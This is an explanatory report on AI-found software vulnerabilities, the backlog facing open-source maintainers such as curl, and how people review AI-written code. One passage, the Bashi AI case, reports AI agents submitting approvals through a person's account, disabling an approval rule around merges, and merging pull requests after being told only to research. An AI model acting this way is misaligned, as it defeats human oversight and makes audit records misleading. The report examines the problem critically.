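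The proposal also assumes that most security fixes are local and one or two lines long. That assumption fits missing bounds checks better than the flaws in 1Password's test, which needed more extensive fixes. A generator could still require every web request to pass a permission check, but someone would have to decide what that check should allow.

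## People checking what AI reports

A vulnerability in someone else's software gets fixed only when the people who maintain the code accept a report and change the program. In open-source projects these maintainers are often volunteers, and because of AI searches, they now get far more reports than they used to. The fullest public record of what happens to these reports comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers had similarly capable models.

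### From candidate to patch

In May 2026, about 50 partner organisations were using Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities, while Anthropic searched open-source projects. Anthropic's published figures cover the open-source findings.

Each finding starts as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before triage. Anthropic sends candidates to six outside security firms and gives priority to critical and high-severity candidates. If a firm finds that a candidate is real and nobody has already fixed the flaw, the maintainers should get a detailed report. They write and release a patch, and may also publish an advisory, as a CVE record or a similar notice on GitHub, telling users which versions to replace. The details normally stay private for up to 90 days, to give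 users time to update before attackers learn of the flaw.

Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers have asked for everything Claude finds. By 2 November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings had gone out this way, according to Anthropic (2026).

### More candidates than reviewers

The table compares the November figures with the 22 May figures from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. The last column shows the average daily increase over the 164 days between the two dates.

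| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported to maintainers, by either route | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

Claude produced about 91 new candidates a day and the firms reviewed about 27, so the number of unreviewed candidates grew from 21,119 to 31,590. If Claude had stopped searching on 2 November, the firms would have needed more than three years to review the rest at the same pace. Some of these candidates don't need a firm's attention because they have already gone directly to maintainers, but they make up only about a tenth of the backlog.

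After the review, there is a second queue for reporting confirmed findings to maintainers. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the other 4,147 were already known or were bugs that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Anthropic says many others are real but unreported because of limited capacity. Confirmed findings increased by 26 a day and reports of them by only about nine, so hiring more people to reproduce crashes would mostly have lengthened the second queue.

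### Two counts of fixes

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, calls these results damning. VulnCheck counts 217 fixes, while Anthropic's dashboard for the same date shows 629.

The lower number comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that the company has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down its 7,349 entries. Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn 419. Of the remaining 5,276, the ledger listed 4,866 as reported but not yet fixed, 193 as not yet reported, and 217 as fixed.

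The higher number covers every reported vulnerability for which the maintainers have since released a fix. The ledger lists the project's name and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends, so the gap most likely exists because about 400 patched findings are still within that period. Anthropic has not confirmed this. VulnCheck's own research suggests that 217 is too low. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, and maintainers usually publish such a record when they have a fix, although some of the 442 may concern software outside the ledger.

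Even the higher number is only 12% of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's headline figure of 0.6% compares 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, including those that Anthropic had not reported and that maintainers could hardly be expected to fix.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 vulnerabilities with CVE records. The flaws may be of little use to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them in time. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing the exploitation rate for other vulnerabilities of similar severity.

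### What the 94.2% counts

The firms judged 6,009 of 6,376 findings to be valid, a true-positive rate of 94.2%. VulnCheck asks how the rate could have risen from 90.8% in May while duplicates and withdrawals were accumulating.

Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the firm confirms that the bug is real. This holds even if somebody had already reported the bug, so marking a finding as a duplicate doesn't change the true-positive rate. Anthropic also counts bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code isn't normally reachable.

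Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Findings that repeat an issue already known elsewhere are marked "withdrawn", as are retracted findings and entries that Anthropic replaced after editing the details. Under this definition, the 1,654 duplicates are no evidence that Claude's findings were false. VulnCheck instead takes them as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports sat in a queue. The duplicates still took up people's time, because Anthropic had already reported many of them before it noticed, so some maintainers received two reports of the same bug.

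The published figures don't give the share of reviewed findings that were both real and new. Subtracting all the duplicates and withdrawals from the 6,009 confirmed findings would leave 62% of the findings reviewed. The share would be higher because some of the duplicates and withdrawals came from the direct route, but excluding bugs that maintainers won't fix would lower it.

The 94.2% rate also depends on who reviews the candidates. Anthropic hires the firms that do this, and acknowledges that they sometimes make mistakes and that patches are a more reliable measure of impact. The rate does not apply to the 31,590 unreviewed candidates, because the most serious candidates were reviewed first.

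A real bug can also be less serious than the model's rating suggests. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 1,587 were valid, but only 1,094 (62% of the 1,752) deserved a high or critical rating. By November, the firms' ratings matched Claude's exactly for 88% of 1,868 findings. But this comparison covers only reviewed findings on the ledger. Anthropic reports the most serious findings first, so many that the firms downgraded may never have reached the ledger.

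### What curl's maintainers received

curl is a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In 2025, fewer than 5% of the vulnerability reports it received were legitimate, according to an estimate by its maintainer Daniel Stenberg in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Stenberg closed the scheme that paid for reports, and later reopened submissions without the payments. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, he writes that invented reports have almost disappeared since spring 2026. The difficulty now is a large volume of mostly accurate ones.

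In late October, a curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service for open-source projects, which sends its findings without human review. On 5 November, the service emailed the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium severity and 44 rated low. Stenberg (2026) gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
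| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The report in the last row had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. VulnCheck and Poireault quote an earlier count of 34 reports, of which six were vulnerabilities, 19 were not, and nine were still awaiting a verdict.

These results help explain the argument over the 94.2%. The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 reports, or 91%, which is close to the outside firms' figure. But only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standards. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks the scanner labels bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Results were similar for wolfSSL, an encryption library. Only two of its 74 reports were false, but just five led to CVE records, according to *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026).

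Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability depends partly on a project's own rules. *not a security issue* (2026) describes a different scan of curl, in which the tools had read the project's published policy. The tools found that a deeply nested form could crash the program, and built a 150,000-line configuration file to prove it. They then classed the crash as a bug with no security consequences, along with other faults that require control of curl's command line. Anyone with that control can already make curl do much worse than crash.

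A written policy won't settle every case, and curl's standard has been changing. Stenberg says the project now rejects improbable low-severity cases more often than it used to. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports it received were ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of this batch. The stricter standard, rather than the scanner, may explain some of that difference.

### Why unreviewed reports may do worse

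In an earlier test, penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking systems with permission, examined 97 of OSS Scanner's findings from 48 projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid.

All 97 findings were of high or critical severity, whereas nearly everything curl received was rated low. Claude had also rated only 34 of the 1,868 externally reviewed findings in Anthropic's severity comparison as low. Low-severity bugs are the most likely to fall outside a project's definition of a vulnerability, so a batch of them would have a low confirmation rate even if the model analysed the code equally well.

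Removing the outside firms also removes the step that catches wrong reports. At the November rate, the firms would reject about 6% of findings, which is too few to explain curl's results. Only four of curl's 45 reports failed to identify a bug, so most of the difference must come from severity and curl's definition of a vulnerability.

curl is also an unusually well-examined program. VulnCheck recalls that an earlier scan with Mythos Preview had listed five vulnerabilities in it, of which curl confirmed one, called one an ordinary bug and rejected three. After repeated searches, the flaws that remain may mostly be obscure. Stenberg complains of reports that depend on combinations of options nobody is likely to use.

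But the scanner has found serious flaws in curl too. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one that OSS Scanner had found in the code for uploading data over HTTP/2, a protocol for web traffic. In rare conditions, a malicious server could exploit the flaw to run its own code on the user's machine. Stenberg calls it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Curl's users would have been worse off if the project had stopped accepting AI reports because most describe minor problems.

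### Who should do the triage

One way to divide up this work is to pay for experts to check the findings, as OpenAI's Patch the Planet does. Engineers from Trail of Bits review the findings before they reach maintainers (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*). This spares maintainers most of the false reports, but the programme can grow only as fast as it can add reviewers, a problem Anthropic also ran into.

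Experts can help with much more than triage for the most serious flaws, though few projects could expect that much help with every bug. The security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical vulnerability in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and another firm, Wiz, found it independently. PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes. OpenAI says it spent two months coordinating the response, in which Cloudflare and other companies prepared protections before the details became public.

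OSS Scanner leaves triage to maintainers. When Anthropic launched it in October, the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had sent almost 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who wanted them. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software libre* (2026) reports that there had already been 116 requests to add projects. Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs to distrust and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports. Unreviewed findings have no 90-day deadline.

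This can work well for a team with time to spare. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which works on an encryption library, praised Anthropic's reports in a comment quoted by Help Net Security. He called a report with a working exploit "basically job done for an engineer", who can confirm it immediately. Anthropic says the service is for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. But Stenberg is considering whether curl should leave if the findings remain this trivial.

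Reports that no person has reviewed can shift work to maintainers. According to Stenberg, AI-written reports are always too long, and people are still better at explaining a problem briefly. Some of the patches supplied with the 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often the team had to analyse the report and write the fix itself.

curl has also tried to limit the load. In July its maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports at all, except from paying support customers. Stenberg reports that the break restored their energy and let them return to neglected work, with no known harm to users, though he adds that it was too early to be certain.

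Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public. This lets outsiders help assess the problem and check the fix, though it doesn't reduce the work on each report. It also gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw before the next release. Stenberg accepts that risk for these flaws but keeps more serious ones private.

Money could relieve the pressure if it paid for maintainers' time. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* then announced a $35 million fund of Claude usage credits. Credits can help reproduce bugs and draft patches, but they can't pay a volunteer to take a day off from another job. They can also be spent on more scans.

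### Companies that fix their own code

Companies with security staff have been fixing flaws much faster. Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by November, or about 16 a day. That total includes flaws that people found without AI, so it doesn't measure AI's contribution, but it shows how many fixes a large organisation can produce when it employs people to write, test and release them. The open-source projects in Anthropic's figures together patched about three reported flaws a day.

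Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial product, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks after its release. Anthropic explains that these customers were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and on coordinating disclosure with outsiders.

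A company that searches its own software can skip several steps because its engineers already know what the program is for and which parts attackers can reach, and they don't have to persuade another organisation to act. Managers can also move people from new features to repairs. A volunteer project has no spare staff to reassign, and outsiders can add to its workload without asking.

Having staff doesn't protect a company from the surge. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, says that both companies and open-source maintainers are being pushed to the limit of their capacity, and that bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reports, are struggling to keep up.

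### Verification, repair or deployment

Anthropic describes human triage as the rate-limiting step on its dashboard. Triage does limit how many verified reports the company can send, but more triage wouldn't necessarily lead to many more patches. Between May and November, maintainers received at least 21 new reports a day and patched about three. Several told Anthropic in May that they had very little spare capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design fixes.

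On 2 November, 4,458 reported findings had no known patch. At three patches a day, clearing them would take about four years. That estimate probably overstates the problem, because many of the findings may be minor bugs that can wait or that a project has decided not to fix. Anthropic can also miss fixes that maintainers release without an advisory. Even so, repair seems to limit the volunteer projects in this record more than verification does.

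Triage and repair overlap, because a maintainer has to understand a bug before fixing it, and understanding it is most of the work of triage. Stenberg asks people to include a program that triggers the fault so that the team can confirm the bug and then turn the program into a test for the fix. A good report therefore saves effort at both stages, while an unreviewed one creates more checking for people who are already short of time for repairs.

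curl's experience shows that a skilled team can do both quickly. In 13 days it reached a verdict on all 45 reports and dealt with 30 of the 41 actual bugs. But it did so only a couple of weeks after Stenberg had described its main maintainers as overloaded and close to their limits, so this isn't a pace that the project could keep up all year.

Much less is known about deployment, when users install the patch. Anthropic counts a vulnerability as patched once the maintainers release a fix, and warns that this doesn't mean many people have installed it. For a company like Microsoft, which can produce thousands of fixes a year, getting customers to install them could well be the slowest step. Measuring deployment would require data on how many machines still run the vulnerable versions, which the Glasswing figures don't include.

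Releasing a patch can also increase the danger for people who haven't installed it, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Attackers can then use AI to look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fix, as Stenberg reports researchers do as soon as curl announces a set of vulnerabilities and fixes.

Faster discovery is also shortening the time allowed for repairs. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the 90-day limit with 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days, and Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details. The curl project needed 29 days to release the fix for its serious HTTP/2 flaw, even after shortening its usual eight-week release cycle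 to six weeks.

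## People checking what AI writes

Someone who triages a vulnerability report knows where to look and what should go wrong, but a reviewer of a code change knows neither. The flaw may be in any line, in a missing check, or in how the change affects code elsewhere, and most changes contain no vulnerability.

Suppose an AI agent makes a 300-line change to a photo-sharing site so that people can download a whole album. The reviewer has to work out who can call the new code, notice that nothing checks whether the album belongs to the person requesting it, and consider what happens when an album holds 50,000 photos. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, they still have to decide when to stop looking. But if a vulnerability report says that changing the album number in the request returns a stranger's photos, anyone with two test accounts can confirm it in minutes, and triage can end once the fault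 is reproduced.

People judge code more consistently when they know which flaw to look for. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, each of the 1,080 programs came from a task built around one type of flaw, and reviewers checked only for that type. A second reviewer independently read 108 of them, and the study reports agreement of 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a program they labelled secure could still contain other kinds of flaws.

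### Early experiments with coding assistants

The best-known experiments used older models and tested people writing code with an assistant, who therefore also had to review its suggestions. *Helpful or Harmful?* summarises several of them. In a study of 47 people by Perry and colleagues (2023), those using OpenAI's code-davinci-002 wrote less secure code on four of five tasks, yet rated their solutions as more secure. Sandoval and colleagues (2023) studied 58 people on a single task in C and found only marginal differences.

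The two results may differ because the studies used different tasks. Even in the Perry study, one task in five didn't show the effect, so a study with a single task could easily miss it. Asare and colleagues had 25 people work both with and without GitHub Copilot on two memory-safety problems, and found that Copilot improved security on the harder one.

The overconfidence that Perry and colleagues found matters for review, because someone who believes the code is safe has little reason to keep checking it. Such overconfidence is also hard to correct. Serafini and colleagues gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT rigged to recommend MD5, an insecure hashing method. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompt overcame participants' over-reliance on the chatbot.

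### How many flaws reviewers catch

In *CodeWars*, Chaudhary, Colombo and colleagues tested 32 students at two universities. At the University of Waikato, 14 students received a list of three types of flaw and had to say which were present in each of five short programs. One program contained all three types. The table covers the other four, where students could also report a type that wasn't there.

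| Program | Average share of students reporting a type that was present | Average share reporting a type that was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 61.5% | 53% |
| Written by people, first | 54.5% | 37% |
| Written by people, second | 42.5% | 35% |
| Written by people, badly formatted | 60% | 10% |

The middle column shows that students reported about half of the flaws that were present. For the AI-written program, they were almost as likely to report a flaw that was absent, so guessing could explain most of their apparent success. That program was also unusual because the researchers had asked the AI to include vulnerabilities.

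The 18 students at Cardiff University worked without a list and rated each program from 1 (error-free) to 5 (many errors). On average, they gave a secure program written by an expert 2.66, slightly worse than the 2.43 they gave a flawed login page written by AI. These groups were small, and students' results are a poor guide to how professional reviewers would perform.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which experienced developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. The AI's comments redirected their attention, and they found more minor problems without finding additional serious ones. They saved no time and were no more confident in their conclusions. The paper also cites a study of automated review in industry that covered 4,335 pull requests. Developers used much of the feedback but complained that some of it was wrong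 or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer on average to close.

### Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code

Labelling AI-written code is an obvious way to encourage more careful review. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Different participants saw the same passage with and without the label, so any difference had to come from the label.

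Participants spent longer looking at labelled passages, by up to 60% for the more complex ones. The distance their eyes jumped between stops, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, stayed about the same. Twenty participants said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The files contained deliberate faults, but the researchers didn't score how many each participant found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

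*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) asked each participant to review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The study varied the supposed author's job title and whether the code was labeled as AI-assisted. The author's seniority biased the ratings, but the AI label did not. Labeling therefore seems a weak safeguard, and a senior engineer's name on an AI-written change could distort the review more than the label does.

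### What happens in real projects

GitHub shows whether anyone reviewed a pull request before developers merged it into the project's code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people.

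But many of those reviews weren't independent. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, only the developer who had used the agent examined the code. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues warn that agents' work appears to get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* doesn't count authors as reviewers of their own pull requests, and its figure is much higher. Of 230 agent pull requests merged in May and early June 2026, 44.3% had no human reviewer. The median time to merge ranged from 11 minutes for OpenAI's Codex to 4.3 hours for Cursor. Eleven minutes is enough to read a small change carefully, but not a large one.

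Reviewers can be harder on agents than on colleagues. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared about 1,000 pull requests from agents, nearly all from one called Devin, with a similar number from people in the same five projects. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. Among the pull requests that nobody else approved, 61% of the people's were merged anyway, usually by their authors, compared with 12% of the agents'. In one project, reviewers let an agent's fix stall even though a person had submitted the same change and got it merged.

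None of these figures measures how closely anyone read the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that only 15.4% of merged agent pull requests needed visible work from a reviewer, such as requesting a correction or making one. The rest may have been good enough as they were, or the reviewers may have barely looked. Agarwal and colleagues also cite research by Yu and colleagues, which found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. The reviewers may have grown careless, or they may have had good reason to trust agents that were improving.

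### Approvals that an agent submitted

Even a formal approval may not show that a person made a decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London company whose software analyses confidential financial documents. Manji leads its three-person engineering team. The company was preparing for SOC 2, an outside audit of how it protects customers' data, and planned to show that someone other than the author had approved every change.

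From 3 October 2026, all 263 changes merged into the main code, excluding routine updates by a bot, had such an approval. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's GitHub account, so to an auditor the record would look like one person checking another's work. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which. An agent had also helped write at least 57 of the 71 changes.

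The agents could also get around the rule. During an emergency security fix a few days earlier, their scripts had turned off the approval requirement before each merge and restored it afterwards. They could do this because they shared Manji's account. The agents didn't reliably follow written instructions either. In August, one that had been told only to do research and report merged two pull requests.

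The team's two other engineers described their reviews in a survey. One usually read much of each change but not every line, and used AI agents to read the code, run tests and draft the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve the change. Someone who works this way can catch an agent's false alarm, but may never look at code in which the agent found nothing.

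Both engineers said that review helped most when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or extreme values. One ran a test five times and it failed three times, although the automatic checks had passed. The same engineer approved two other changes on the condition that somebody fix a wrong figure first, but GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

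Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only people's approvals, and letting only people change the rules. A reviewer whose approval depends on a change should request it and withhold approval until it is made. The team had not yet adopted separate accounts. The evidence comes from one small company, and Manji managed the engineers who answered the survey, but the same ambiguity can arise wherever agents use people's accounts.

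### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept the output of a system that is usually right. In their 2010 review of research, Parasuraman and Manzey distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice. They found that automation bias affects both experts and beginners, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. They explain it largely by the fact that people with several things to do pay less attention to a system that seems to work well without them.

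A code reviewer commits an error of omission by approving the album download because the tests pass and the AI reviewer flags no problems, and an error of commission by applying an AI reviewer's mistaken fix. The bias can also start before the review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI tool that links a change to the wrong problem report. If the author accepts the link without checking it, later tools summarise the change based on the wrong report and may assign it to a reviewer with the wrong expertise.

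Most of the evidence on how well people check AI output comes from fields other than software. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) relies on a study of AI-assisted pathology for the effect of time pressure, and notes that the setting is not software review. Code reviewers may do better than pathologists because they can run the program, or worse because they have so many changes to approve.

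One remedy is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the AI's verdict first is no longer an independent check. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 30% of vulnerabilities and a person working alone misses 40%. If their misses are unrelated, 12% of vulnerabilities escape both. But if a clean verdict from the AI makes the person less careful, and they miss 80% of the vulnerabilities that the AI missed, 24% escape both.

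However, the person has to review the whole change without help, which takes the time the AI was supposed to save. A team could do this for a random sample of changes and the most sensitive code, and compare the two verdicts to see what each reviewer misses.

Teams can also plant known vulnerabilities among the changes and remove them before release. This gives reviewers a reason to stay alert through a long run of clean code, and the team learns their catch rate. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted flaws, or 60%, and also find nine that weren't planted. If they are equally good at spotting both kinds, there were about 15 unplanted flaws and they missed about six.

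That estimate is rough because a result of 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate of about 39% to 78%, which would put the number of missed flaws between about 3 and 14. If the planted flaws are easier to spot than natural ones, the number missed is higher. Ghanem suggests planting errors in the requirements too, since code can correctly implement a bad requirement.

### Senior sign-off

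The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported in March 2026, citing the Financial Times, that Amazon had begun requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. An internal briefing had linked a series of incidents to such changes.

Amazon disputed this, telling Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports Amazon's explanation that the one incident happened because an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. If that is right, reviewing AI-written code more strictly wouldn't have addressed the cause.

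The case for senior sign-off is that experienced engineers know more about how a system can fail and have the authority to reject a change. But there are few of them, and they have other work. An Anthropic product lead quoted by O'Reilly describes senior engineers overwhelmed by AI-written pull requests from junior colleagues who may not have tested them. This is a reason to make engineers responsible for testing their own changes before anyone else reviews them.

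Large changes are also harder to review. Salesforce found that AI was producing larger changes spread across unrelated files, and reviewers who read them file by file struggled to see what each change was meant to do. The company concluded that review by a second person was becoming a less reliable safeguard, even though it was still taking place.

### Anthropic's move away from universal approval

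In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said that the company's AI reviewer examined nearly every pull request but left approval to people. Engineers were producing three times as much code as a year earlier, and reviewers only skimmed many pull requests. With the AI reviewer, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%.

By July, people no longer had to review every change to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cat Wu explains in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) that a designated owner still reads every change to the product's core, while Claude alone reviews many changes to its outer layers. The team started with people reviewing everything and, over more than six months, dropped human review for particular files once the AI reviewer seemed to catch every problem in them. When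 a change causes an incident, the team adds that change to the tests for future versions of the reviewer.

Even if the AI reviewer had caught all 50 known problems in a set of files, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. Once people stop reading those files, the team has fewer ways to discover what the AI overlooked.

The team has since adopted fixed levels. A classifier reads each change and assigns its risk, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of an Anthropic post from October.

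| Risk | Examples | People who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions that a switch can turn off | None, if automated reviews and security checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, caching, the automatic updater, system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few special cases | Two |

A second classifier can trigger human review even when the level doesn't require it. Every change also goes through tests and a separate automated security review. Most new features are released to Anthropic's staff before customers, and the team can quickly switch off a faulty one.

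From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team later reversed fell by over 40%. An exact doubling and a fall of exactly 40% would have meant 20% more reversals in total. That is a good result for ordinary faults, but it is weaker evidence about vulnerabilities, because a team reverses a change when somebody notices a problem, and a missing permission check can go unnoticed for years.

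In November, Anthropic began offering customers a similar system, Claude Ship. A team writes a policy that can let Claude approve routine changes and require a person to approve others. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes the company's warning that the tool "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), Anthropic advises most customers to begin in a mode where Claude only observes. In that mode, they can compare Claude's verdicts with their reviewers', which works best if the reviewers decide first.

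### The case for automating line-by-line review

The most common argument for automating review is the volume of code. At OpenAI, a team that wrote no code by hand merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months and ended up with roughly a million lines of code, according to Understanding Data's *Throughput Inverts Merge Philosophy*. Each engineer averaged about 3.5 pull requests a day, so reviewing everything would mean reading over 2,300 lines per engineer per day, on top of any other work. The article adds that a pull request waiting four hours for review also holds up the agents whose work depends on it.

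Cloudflare uses up to seven specialised AI agents to examine each code change, and another agent combines their findings. The system approves clean code and blocks changes with serious problems or vulnerabilities. The company has used it on tens of thousands of changes and describes its accuracy as impressive, though that is its own assessment.

Faster merging can mean more failures even if each change is as safe as before. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on the company's busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74 a day as AI came to write more than 80% of new code. Incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes.

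People can approve every change even at high volume, at least for some kinds of work. In August, Anthropic engineers made the Claude website and desktop app about three times faster by merging more than 3,000 AI-written changes in two weeks. People approved every one, and the company reported no rollbacks or incidents affecting customers, according to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026). But speed is easy to measure, and the team could write a check that rejected any change that slowed the program. Security in general has no equivalent measure, and many vulnerabilities take longer than two weeks to find.

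Andrew Wesie of Theori, which audited 28 AI-built applications, told Help Net Security that teams have no choice but to automate line-by-line review and the search for vulnerabilities. Wesie would keep people in charge of threat models, overall architecture and product decisions. Bashi AI's engineers gave some support to this division of work when they said that reading the changed lines on their own added little.

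Anthropic's replacement for Git, the standard system for storing code and its history, is a larger example. @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側* reports that a team of seven built it in five months, while the company's merges rose from about 2,500 to over 30,000 a day. All the engineers rated Claude better than themselves at writing code. They reviewed the intent of each change instead of every line, and made the overall design decisions themselves. Their supervision did change the outcome, because they often had to stop Claude when it broke one of the system's core constraints or made something too complicated.

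The division is less clear for flaws such as the missing check in the album download. Someone reviewing only the intent would see a reasonable feature. The threat model may state that people can see only their own albums, but the flaw is in the code that should enforce this rule, and only the AI reviewer would read that code. A person could still test the rule by requesting a stranger's album, which would take much less time than reading 300 lines.

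Reading code also gives people knowledge they need later. O'Reilly reports that Anthropic expected its engineers, for now, to understand every line an agent wrote, partly so that they could respond quickly to incidents. Similarly, Bainbridge argued in 1983 that industrial operators who only supervise an automated machine lose the skills they need when it fails. An engineer who stops reading the code may eventually struggle to write an accurate threat model for it.

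## Deciding which steps need a person

An organisation whose engineers no longer read every line of code has to decide what they should still check. That decision is part of its oversight architecture, meaning which steps AI performs, which steps a person must approve and who is responsible for the result. The table compares five designs.

| Design | Who acts and who checks | What it catches | Where it fails |
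|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds, a person confirms | AI searches existing code, and a person reproduces each candidate finding | False reports and inflated severity ratings | Nobody sees the flaws that the search missed, and reports can outnumber reviewers |
| AI writes, a person reviews everything | AI changes the code, and a person approves every change | Unwanted features, bad designs and some flaws | Reviewers skim as the volume grows |
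| AI writes, another AI reviews, a person samples | A second model checks every change, and a person reads a selection | Flaws that the second model recognises, and patterns in its mistakes | Both models miss a flaw that isn't in the sample |
| Deterministic gates decide, a person handles exceptions | Tests, analysers or proofs pass or block AI's changes | The types of flaw that the gates cover | Nobody wrote a rule for the flaw |
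| People own only the specification and the power to stop | AI writes, checks and releases the code | Bad requirements, and failures that people notice | The flaw causes no visible trouble until an attacker uses it |

Confirming what AI finds is the easiest of these jobs for a person, because each report makes a specific claim. In *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, the code-auditing firm SRLabs recommends accepting a finding only if it comes with a program that reproduces the fault, a failing test, or an argument showing how an attacker could reach the dangerous code. SRLabs also recommends limiting the number of findings per change, because teams learn to ignore findings when the supply is unlimited.

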